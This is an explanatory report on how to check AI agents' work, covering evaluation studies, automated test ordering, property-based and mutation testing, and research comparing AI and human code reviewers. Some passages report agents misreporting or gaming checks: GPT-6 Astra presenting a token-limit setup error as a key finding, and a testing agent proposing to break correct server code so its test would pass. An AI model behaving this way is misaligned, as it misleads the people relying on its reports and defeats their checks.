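Recent models make very few mistakes on tasks with a clear right answer. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared them with 12 junior accountants on four simplified accounting tasks. The accountants scored about 37% on average, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts and never needed more than ten minutes. The study covered only four tasks, and Barton works for Mercor, which supplies AI developers with experts and data. But if the results hold more widely, a junior accountant who recalculates the agent's figures will introduce more errors than they find.

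The tasks were well defined, though, and much office work is not. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on tax work with messy records and incomplete instructions. In one case, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, because the rule requires two years of residence in the five years before the sale.

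Every statement in that answer is true, so a reviewer who checked each one would approve it. But the answer omits something that matters only if the sale is delayed, which happens often enough with property. To find the omission, the reviewer has to consider Anna's situation and ask what else she needs to know before she decides, because nothing in the answer would prompt that question.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

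In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), researchers graded AI models' work against the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. All of the work would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted it. The researchers had already dropped one basic task, making simple charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. The 65% covers only work that remains difficult, so it understates how much of Epoch's routine work a model can do.

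One of the failures was a reasoning error in a report. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set each model's token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these runs as an important finding about what the models could do. The figure, names and formats were all correct, but GPT-6 Astra inferred the wrong cause for the figure.

A reviewer could have caught this by opening a few of the runs that had no answer and looking at how they ended. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed it. The most surprising result in an agent's report generally deserves an early look at the raw data, because setup errors often produce surprising results, and an agent that hasn't noticed the error may present the result as its main finding.

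The next round, in November, tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general benchmarks. So a high benchmark ranking doesn't guarantee that a model's work can go out without correction.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a similar result with different tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

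Epoch and METR both chose tasks that call for judgment, and their staff graded the results for quality. They were therefore likely to find more weak reasoning than broken references, so their tests don't show which is more common in ordinary reports. The tests do show that the strongest models of late 2026 still make serious errors of judgment, while most of the evidence for frequent simple errors comes from older models.

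### Two places to check a data analysis

A data analysis can go wrong in the plan or in the handling of the data. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated these separately for an agent that answers questions about people's sleep, exercise and medical records. Data scientists assessed the agent's plans for statistical analysis, and software engineers helped to assess the code that carried them out, using 173 tests for 25 questions. The agent ran on Gemini 2.0 models, which are now old, but checking the plan and the data handling separately is just as useful for reviewing a newer agent's work.

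Suppose the library asks an agent how late its overdue books usually come back. The agent plans to average the number of days late over all the books members returned last year. This leaves out every book that is still missing, so the answer will be too low if the library wants to know how long overdue books are gone. The code can carry out this plan perfectly and pass any test written from it. A librarian who can't program could still spot the problem by reading the one-sentence plan.

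Data handling needs a different check. If one branch of a library records 3 April as 03/04 in its loan data and another records it as 04/03, a program that assumes a single format will misread one of them. It may report an error for 25 April, because there is no 25th month, but it will read 3 April as 4 March without any warning, making the date wrong by about a month. The plan is sound and the code looks right, so to find this interface mismatch between the file and the program, the reviewer has to trace a few records from each branch back to the original loans.

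## Choosing automated checks for each kind of defect

Automated checks should run before any person starts reading, and the fastest should run first. If a type checker can find an error in a second, the whole system shouldn't be started for a long test to find it.

| Order | Check | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parsing and type checking | Code with the rules of the language, and each call with the function's declared inputs | Declared types |
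| 2 | Package and lockfile lookup | Each imported package with the project's list and the public registry | An internet connection |
| 3 | Schema comparison | The fields one side supplies with the fields the other side reads | A description of the data on both sides |
| 4 | Contract test | One side's real reply with what the other side relies on | One side running |
| 5 | End-to-end test | What a user sees with what the request asked for | The whole system running |
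| 6 | Property-based test | Behavior on many generated inputs with a general rule | A rule and a way to generate inputs |
| 7 | Mutation test | Test results on the code with results on deliberately broken copies | Tests that pass |

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package that a project installs. When a change adds a package to it, someone should find out what it does, because looking up the name shows only that the package exists. A schema describes the fields in a record and their types. A program can compare schemas quickly. Mothukuri and Parizi's detectors, which include such a comparison, took a median of 47 milliseconds per file.

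### A field with two names

Suppose the library's account page greets members by name. The server, in Python, supplies the name in a field called "user_name":

```python
class Member(TypedDict):
    user_name: str

def get_member(member_id: int) -> Member:
    return {"user_name": find_name(member_id)}
```

The page is in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, and reads "username":

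```typescript
type Member = { username: string };
const member: Member = await response.json();
heading.textContent = "Hello, " + member.username;
```

Members will see "Hello, undefined". The Python type checker passes the server because the function returns the record it declares. The TypeScript checker passes the page because it doesn't have access to the server code and assumes the page is correct in declaring the reply a "Member". The package lookup also passes, since neither side imports anything new.

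The agent's unit tests, which run one part at a time, also pass. The server's test checks for "user_name". The page's test uses a mock, a made-up reply that stands in for the server's. The agent copied the mock's field name from the page's code, so the mock contains "username" and the test page correctly displays "Hello, Ada".

The schema comparison fails first, because the page reads "username" and the server doesn't supply it. If the project has no schemas, a contract test that passes the server's real reply to the code that reads it on the page will fail instead. An end-to-end test will fail only if it checks for the member's name, because the page still loads without an error.

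A project can catch this mismatch earlier by generating the page's "Member" type from the server's schema. The type would then contain "user_name", and the TypeScript checker would reject "member.username" before any test ran.

### Which check catches what

In the table below, "Part" means that a check catches the defect only in some languages or setups, or only with the right test case. The entries are based on how the checks work, not on measured rates. Mutation tests have no column because they assess the tests, not the code.

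| Defect | Types | Packages | Schemas | Contract tests | End-to-end tests | Property-based tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function that does not exist | Part | No | No | Part | Part | Part |
| Package that does not exist | Part | Yes | No | Part | Part | Part |
| Real but unsuitable package | No | Part | No | No | Part | Part |
| Setting that nobody declared | No | No | Part | Part | Part | Part |
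| Different field names on each side | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Part |
| Same field, different units | No | No | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Real function used for the wrong purpose | No | No | No | No | Part | Part |
| Wrong rule or calculation | No | No | No | No | Part | Part |
| Missing feature | No | No | Part | Part | Part | Part |

End-to-end and property-based tests can catch any defect in the table, but they aren't guaranteed to, because someone has to choose the right case and know the right result.

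A real function used for the wrong purpose passes most of these checks. Suppose the library's date module has two functions, "days_between", which counts every day, and "open_days_between", which skips Sundays, when the library is closed. The late fee should count every day, but the agent calls "open_days_between". Both functions take two dates and return a whole number, so the types match. The agent adds no new package, the fee field keeps its name, and the contract test receives a whole number as expected.

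An end-to-end test with a book due on Monday and returned on Friday also passes, because no Sunday falls in between. If the member returns the book on Tuesday of the following week, it is eight days late and the fee should be $1.00, but the page shows 80 cents. A property-based test could check that each day after the third adds 20 cents, and it would fail as soon as the generated dates included a Sunday.

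Tufano and colleagues found 36 cases in which AI-written code used the wrong existing function, so this mistake is not rare. A reader may miss it too, because judging whether a call does what the user intended often requires knowledge of the library it comes from, as *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) notes. The same paper found that a plain-language description of the code made most bugs visible, 156 of 191 for a DeepSeek model and 169 of 203 for Claude Opus. Of the bugs that people could review this way, 43.6% to 46.7% arose because the request left something unspecified. Tests can't resolve these cases until someone decides what the program should do.

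### Tighter contracts and stronger models

Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, studied what happens when a contract leaves details open. They used language models to develop 44 Python modules that rely only on the standard library, most of them replacements for popular packages. A developer wrote and froze a contract for each module before any code existed. Ding and Stevens later ran human-written tests for the same jobs, which the models had not seen.

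| Module | Unseen tests passed | What the contract fixed |
|---|---|---|
| yaml | 67 of 67 | A standardized or tightly specified interface |
| dotenv | 53 of 56 | A standardized or tightly specified interface |
| markdown | 80 of 110 | The core, but not all of the extended syntax |
| retry | 7 of 36 | Behavior, but not parameter names or types |
| filelock | 0 of 13 | Behavior, but not parameter names or types |

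All 44 modules had passed their own correctness tests, so the zero for "filelock" means that a program written for the usual interface can't use the module, not that the module fails to lock files. For 33 of 40 modules, the unseen tests required names that the contract had never specified. A few more lines in the contract could have prevented many of these interface mismatches.

Ding and Stevens report that adding names, error behavior and exclusions to a contract improved compatibility more than switching to a stronger model, but they give no figures for that comparison. The table doesn't isolate the contract's effect either, because YAML is a widely used standard that the models probably knew well. Still, adding names and error behavior to a request takes minutes, so it is worth trying before paying for a stronger model.

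### Tests that share the author's mistake

Agents often write the tests after the code, in the same session. If an agent has misread the request, as with the library's free days, its tests will probably contain the same misreading.

For *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models and kept the hardest one to detect for each task. Each model then wrote tests either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new conversation that contained only the task description. Tests written in the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for those written in a new one. Both rates are low partly because the researchers left out easy faults.

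The difference did not show up in line coverage, the usual measure of testing. Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run, and it was above 95% for every model in both arrangements. Asking the models to reason step by step before writing tests didn't solve the problem. Showing them the description along with the code improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone.

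Real bugs give a similar result. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for 318 faulty Java methods. One method was supposed to treat two texts as equal if they had the same characters, but it returned "false" when Java stored them differently. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring "false". On average, 3.84% of the tests written from faulty code required the faulty behavior, and only 2.98% exposed it. A test that requires a bug will fail when someone fixes the bug, so the fix will look like the error.

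| What the model saw | Bugs found (average, of 318) |
|---|---|
| Faulty code | 45 |
| Faulty code and a description of what it should do | 52 |
| Neither, only the surrounding code | 55 |
| Description only | 73 |

The models wrote these descriptions themselves from the faulty code, so the gain didn't depend on outside information. They were worse at finding the bug when shown the faulty code than when shown only the code around it. Models that reason before answering wrote tests that required the bug more often than models that don't (4.61% of tests against 2.94%), which is a reason not to expect stronger models to solve the problem. However, the models tested were from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with models from late 2026.

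Tests of repairs can fail in the same way. Cai and colleagues found some tests that matched the model's own repair but not the developer's, and others that were too weak to distinguish faulty behavior from correct behavior.

The best remedy is to have a separate session write the tests from the request, without access to the code, as Ding and Stevens did. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) recommend a short list of rules with one test for each. They found that a tester who has to guess a rule will either miss the bug or reject correct code. For the late fee, the list could say that the fee is zero on day 3, 20 cents on day 4 and $2.40 on day 15. A person should write or check those amounts, because a new session of the same model could misread the request again.

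### Rules from the request and rules from the code

Property-based tests are useful for delegated work because a single rule can cover cases nobody thought to list. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried them on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. They used two testing agents, both running on Claude Opus 5. One derived its rules from the code alone, while the other wrote its rules from the requirements before it was allowed to open the code.

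The two agents found 169 bugs in total: 70 found by both, 56 only by the agent with the requirements, and 43 only by the agent without them. The agent with the requirements needed 566 tests, and the other needed 1,384. Their instructions also differed, so the source of the rules may not explain all of that gap.

The two agents tended to find different defects. Of the bugs that only the agent with the requirements found, 61% involved wrong logic or a wrong sequence of states. In a photo-sharing app, for example, a request to follow a private account stayed pending after the account became public. Of the bugs that only the other agent found, 49% involved the handling of unusual input. It also found an interface mismatch in an events app. The sign-up form checked usernames as typed, but the database stored a slightly different version, so members with certain characters in their usernames couldn't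 log in. No requirement mentioned this conversion, so only an agent that read both pieces of code was likely to find the bug. Both methods are worth using on an important feature.

When two parts of a program disagree, the code can't show which is right. In a chat app, the requirements allowed members with permission to remove others of equal rank. The server followed this rule, but the page hid the remove button. Both testing agents noticed the disagreement, but the one without the requirements proposed changing the server to match the page, which would have made its test pass and broken the correct part.

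How many bugs property-based tests find also depends on the instructions. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in Python libraries for *PBT-Bench*, and agents told to write property-based tests found between 42.1% and 83.4% of them. With a more open-ended request, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped after exposing a single bug, so the request should tell the agent to cover every documented rule. Jing and colleagues left out faults that depend on screen layout, database state or the order of network messages, because random inputs often can't trigger them reliably. Tests can still catch some of these faults. In the study by Shukla and colleagues, one test had several users save files at the same moment and found that the app lost work it had accepted.

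### Testing the tests

Mutation testing makes small deliberate errors in copies of the code, called mutants, and runs the tests on each copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Suppose the library's faulty fee code is "if days > 3: fee = days * 20", in cents, and its only test uses a book 15 days late. A mutant that multiplies by 21 produces 315 instead of 300, so the test fails. A mutant that starts charging after four days still produces 300 and survives, which shows that no test covers a book four days late.

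The agent can add that test and raise the mutation score. But if it takes the expected result from the code, the test will expect 80 cents, when the correct fee is 20 cents. The tests could then reach a perfect score while the fee is still wrong.

The evidence on real bugs shows the same limit. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) analyzed more than 100,000 tests by the same 11 models. When the models wrote tests from correct code, those with higher mutation scores also caught more real bugs (r = 0.86), but the relationship was weak among test suites by a single model. Mutation testing doesn't apply when the goal is to find a bug already in the code, because it requires every test to pass at the start, which excludes any test that exposes the bug. Line coverage was also uninformative for that purpose. Mutation testing should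 therefore come last, after someone has checked the tests' expected results. The surviving mutants are more useful than the score because they point to untested cases.

### The cost of false alarms

People have to investigate false reports as well as real ones. If each report takes 20 minutes to investigate and a share p of them are real (the precision), finding one real defect takes 20/p minutes, which is 21 minutes at 95% precision and 36 at 56%.

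Both levels of precision are realistic. Jing and colleagues cite an earlier agent that tested 100 popular Python packages, and 56% of its reports were valid. In the study by Shukla and colleagues, 193 of 204 failing tests from the agent with the requirements pointed to a bug, as did 186 of 193 from the other agent. The figures from the second study are less certain because the judge was an AI running the same model as the testers, and people checked only 25 of the bugs, though they agreed with the judge on all of them. The agents had also already discarded failures they considered mistaken.

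Maintainers' responses are a harder test. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) filed 180 reports on ten programs, including databases and compilers. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports, and maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136. Maintainers may not have answered the other 71 yet, so those are not necessarily false alarms.

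A false alarm can also damage correct work if someone acts on it. When reviewers in Ding and Stevens's study saw the code without a fixed contract, they raised 19 to 34 findings per module, and compatibility fell by 5.5 percentage points. When each finding had to refer to a clause of the contract or to code quality, they raised only four or five per module, and compatibility did not change.

Type errors, missing packages and mismatched fields are quick to confirm, so checks for them can block a change automatically. For a failed property-based test, the agent should supply the smallest input that causes the failure and the sentence of the request that the result violates. A person can judge both in a minute or two and decide whether the code or the test is wrong before an agent starts a repair.

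### Checks for documents

For a document, ordinary programs can compare the old version with the new one, again starting with the cheapest check.

| Order | Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up links and citations | Sources that do not exist | Real sources that do not support the claim |
| 2 | Count records before and after | Lost or added records | A lost record offset by a duplicate |
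| 3 | Compare totals before and after | Most changed amounts | Correct amounts in the wrong records |
| 4 | Compare everything that should have stayed the same | Unintended changes | Errors in the intended change |
| 5 | Convert the file and convert it back | Information lost in the conversion | Errors that the return step reverses |

The fourth check needs some preparation to avoid false alarms. Suppose an agent rewrites all the dates in a 100-entry ledger, from "3 April 2026" to "2026-04-03", and accidentally changes one amount from $18 to $81. An ordinary comparison, or diff, marks all 100 lines as changed, and a reader can easily miss the wrong amount. If a program first converts the dates in both versions to the same format, the diff shows only that error. When the task is to reorganize entries, the program should match them by a number that stays with each entry. Someone may have to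 add these numbers before the agent starts.

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark measures damage by having a model reverse its own edits, but a reviewer should use an ordinary program to reverse them if possible. If an agent converts a ledger for new accounting software and swaps the columns for money in and money out, it may swap them again when converting the file back. The final file would then match the original, even though the accounting software records every expense as income.

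## What AI reviewers and human reviewers find and miss

The library's free-days error passes the type checker, the contract test and the agent's own tests, so a reviewer has to find it. That reviewer is now often another AI model, and software organizations disagree about whether a person should read the code as well. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe both extremes in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code, while Debian, an operating system project, requires human review of every change. Using both AI and human reviewers is wasteful unless they find different defects, in which case dropping either lets more defects escape.

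### Real bugs that maintainers did not fix

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) compared the bugs that AI agents report with those that project maintainers fix. They took snapshots of 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects from 1 January 2025, then searched the next 18 months of edits and found 2,457 fixes to bugs already present in the snapshots.

Ten models audited the old copies without access to the internet or later edits. Two models that received whole projects each reported fewer than 100 findings across all 20 projects, so for the main test Paina and colleagues divided the files into 740 small groups and ran a separate session on each. The table shows some of the results.

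| Model and effort setting | Findings | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |

Recall and precision count only matches with the 2,457 fixed bugs, so reporting a real bug that nobody fixed lowers a model's precision. No model reached 21% recall or 9% precision. Stronger models and higher effort raised recall mainly by producing more findings, and precision hardly changed.

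But most of the findings were real bugs. Paina and colleagues had a panel of AI judges examine 100 findings from each of nine models and try to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. The panel judged about 85% of the findings valid. A human grader checked 180 of them without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a verdict.

All three figures can be true because they measure different things. Out of 100 typical findings, about 7 match a bug that maintainers fixed, about 78 are real bugs that they did not fix in those 18 months, and about 15 are wrong. Precision against the fixes is therefore 7%, although about 85 of the findings are valid. Recall is the share of the 2,457 fixed bugs that a run found, and the best run found about 510.

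Maintainers will fix some of the other 78 later. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor of the next five to ten years of fixes would score only 26% to 47% precision, because the study covers just 18 months. They also estimate that, at the current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs agents report would remain unfixed for at least a decade. At 20 minutes each, investigating the 8,285 findings from GPT-5.6 Sol would take about 138 hours per project. A team could spend that time confirming real bugs and still not reach most of the ones its users will complain about.

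### Different kinds of bug

Agents and maintainers also differed in the kinds of bug they dealt with.

| Kind of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| No handling for a degenerate value, such as an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
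| Advertised feature that does not exist | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Incorrect public type declaration | 4.5% | 1.1% |

The free-days error is the kind of local fault that agents often report. If the library also lends DVDs but the fee code handles only books, the code is missing a branch. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only in a particular environment (10.8% versus 4.7%) or that someone has to see on the screen (3.8% versus 0.7%).

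This suggests having an AI reviewer check local calculations and conditions first, which would also catch errors that a type checker misses. Human reviewers could then concentrate on the kinds of input users will supply, the requested features, and how the result looks and runs.

Maintainers often fix a bug because a user ran into it, so PROBE mostly compares reading code with using it. The results therefore don't show that people are better than AI at reading code for missing branches. The shares also describe the mix of findings, not ability. An average run reported about 400 missing branches, nearly as many as the 439 that maintainers fixed, but mostly different ones. The code dates from before 2025, so people probably wrote most of it, and today's agents may leave a different mix of defects.

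### Reviewing a single change

AI reviewers do much better when they see the change that introduced a bug. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 such changes from 98 GitHub projects. A human reviewer had found the bug before the merge in half of them, while in the rest the bug was merged and fixed later. The AI reviewers could explore the whole project but weren't told that the change contained a bug.

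The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments for 71.9% of the changes, at about $3 per change. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, scored 47.7% overall.

Yang and colleagues report that human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs in the benchmark, and that people and the best agent together caught 82.1%. The 50% follows from how the benchmark selected its bugs, so it doesn't measure how well people review. The agent caught 64.2% of the other half, which brings the combined figure to 82.1% and shows that the agent could have caught many bugs that people missed. But the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and it doesn't count false alarms.

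The agents were worse at catching bugs that weren't visible in the edited lines, which can include bugs at seams. The odds of catching a bug (the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it) were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in those lines as if the agent had to check other files, know the project or run the program to find it. At that ratio, an agent that catches half of the less visible bugs would catch about 72% of the visible ones. If a change includes both the library's server and its page, a reviewer can see that one uses cents and the other dollars. If an agent edits only the server, the change doesn't show the page, so the reviewer has to open another file to find the mismatch.

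Reviewers were less likely to catch a bug in larger changes and in changes that mixed code, tests and settings. Bug fixes were harder to review than other changes of similar size, perhaps because reviewers concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it affects. One Microsoft developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the problem but would have disrupted how nearly everyone views their mail. The team realized this only after accepting the fix.

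The agents performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from two private codebases at a large company than on changes from GitHub. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the edited lines, compared with 46.1% on GitHub, and this difference explains about a fifth of the drop. The agents also rarely tested their suspicions, and even Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10% of its turns. A prompt that encouraged more exploration improved detection by 5.8% and cost about 10% more, while using several agents improved it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. Improving the instructions is therefore worth doing before adding agents.

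Human reviewers had 2.7 times the agents' odds of catching maintainability problems, but less than half the agents' odds of catching severe bugs. These results support using both kinds of reviewer, although the human figures again come only from bugs that reviewers recorded.

Some AI reviewers catch nearly every bug because they reject so much of what they review. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud in which 12 models reviewed matching pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The test did not cover ordinary programs, but a team should still check how often a reviewer rejects correct changes before letting it block any.

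### When AI reviewers agree

In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so benefits from results that make review look like a problem.

A second reviewer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers that each miss 30% of defects will together miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same defects.

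PROBE shows that AI models tend to miss the same bugs. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times, counted how many of nine of those runs found each of the maintainers' bugs, and checked which of these bugs other models found. Another model found a bug only 5% of the time if none of the nine runs had found it, but 87% of the time if all nine had. If the models had picked bugs at random within each type, these rates would have been between 12% and 17%. For bugs of the same type, Luna's runs also overlapped with each other more than with maintainers' fixes, by a median factor of 6.3.

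Agreement still has some value, since findings that all ten Luna runs reported had a precision of 10.5% against maintainers' fixes, compared with about 7% for a single run. But a clean result from several models is only weak evidence that the code is free of the kinds of bug they all tend to miss.

Coding agents also make the same mistakes as each other when they write programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote a program from the same specification to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. In the repeat, agents wrote 48 versions, using different models and three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult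 or ambiguous parts of the specification. Taking the majority answer of three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

This experiment tested writing, not reviewing, but a reviewer given an ambiguous request could misread it the same way. If the library's request says only "first three days free", a second model may also assume that a book 15 days late should be charged for all 15 days. Asking the library what it meant would be more useful than asking a third model.

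*The Specification as Quality Gate* (March 2026) warned about such shared errors but acknowledged that none of the papers it cited had measured them directly where one model writes and another reviews, without tests or other outside checks. Two later studies come closer to doing so.

### Self-review and cross-review

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems and then review their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

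| Writer | Passed without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Self-review improved GPT-5.5's results considerably but didn't improve Claude's overall. Claude and GPT-5.5 each fixed three of Claude's ten failed solutions, but GPT-5.5 also broke 13 that had passed. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. Most of this pattern could be due to Claude being the stronger model on these problems, rather than to any difference between self-review and cross-review.

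Each solution was a single file, so the experiment can't show how well these models review mismatches between files. Requiring a complete program also encouraged unnecessary rewriting. One fix only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test system from reading the program, rather than correcting its logic. The lesson is to have the reviewer write comments and to rerun the tests after anyone acts on them.

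In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Findings overlapped by 52.2% between sessions of the same model and by 37% to 46% between different models, which suggests that a different model does add something.

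A fresh session alone made little difference. Claude scored 28.6% on a combined measure of recall and precision when it reviewed in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the work, a difference that could be due to chance. Song could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews and excluded one set of them, so these figures are less reliable than those of Xiang and colleagues. The planted errors may also be easier for Claude to notice than its own mistakes.

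Song also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more similar errors. These results aren't from code review, but they are a reason not to expect the problem to disappear as models improve. Models may also overrate their own work. Epoch AI found in November that they preferred it to better human work.

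### How people say they review AI work

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers from 31 countries. Each respondent ranked eight activities by the time they take, once for human-written changes and once for AI-written ones, with 1 as the most time-consuming.

| Review activity | Mean rank for AI-written changes | Shift from human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
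| Reasoning about difficult logic | 3.18 | None |
| Checking tests for risky behavior | 3.38 | 0.49 higher priority |
| Inspecting the surrounding code | 3.42 | 0.44 higher priority |
| Understanding intent from the description | 4.01 | 1.03 lower priority |
| Running the code | 4.91 | 1.08 higher priority |
| Weighing design and maintainability | 5.30 | 0.55 lower priority |
| Coordinating with others | 5.74 | 0.38 higher priority |
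| Writing feedback | 6.06 | 0.81 lower priority |

Understanding the intent of a change took reviewers the most time when a human wrote it, but ranked fourth when an AI did, perhaps because reviewers don't trust an agent's description of its own work. That distrust is reasonable if they read the original request instead. Otherwise, they can't tell that the agent never built a requested feature, such as the library's fee waiver.

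Reviewers also reported being stricter with AI-written changes. When they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Only 23.8% relied mainly on tests to decide when they had checked an AI-written change enough, compared with 41.0% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, 55.2% relied mainly on reasoning through the critical cases themselves.

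Reviewers may not review the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Labeling a revision as AI-written or human-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A reviewer who intends to be strict with AI code may still accept incorrect changes to complex code, where strictness is most needed.

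Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at Microsoft in July and August 2026 and interviewed another 24. Of those surveyed, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward questions such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. These results don't necessarily conflict with the ranking survey, which asked only about understanding intent from the description and about relative time.

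The 82% of respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews than the rest (r = 0.16, p = 0.006). AI review probably didn't cause this, because the interviews suggest that people turn to it when they have too much to review. Most respondents thought AI had improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews, so it may help with each change without offsetting the growth in the number of changes.

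Respondents also saw the limits of AI review. Of them, 54% found that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. One interviewee described AI comments that made no sense but looked plausible enough for authors to follow them and introduce new problems. About 9% of the people invited took part, and all worked at one company that encourages AI use, so results could differ at other firms.

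In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents similarly said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and 58% said they understand the intent of AI-written code but not every detail. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey, which is a reason for caution about the exact percentages, but Microsoft's developers described much the same problem.

### Position, rarity and trust in a tool

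The order of files can affect whether a reviewer finds a defect. Tools such as GitHub normally list a change's files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports an experiment in which 106 participants reviewed a change with two planted defects in different files. Half of the experimental conditions switched the positions of those files. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half of reviewers would find that defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last. Position made no difference for the other defect, so the effect depends on the kind of defect.

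The effect looks much smaller in ordinary projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) checked whether files in 330,343 pull requests later appeared in bug fixes. The share that did was 56.7% for files in first position and 61.5% for files in position 30, a very weak relationship. The sample included only files that somebody edited again in the next pull request, so these shares do not measure how often files contain bugs. File names also aren't random, so position could partly reflect the kind of file.

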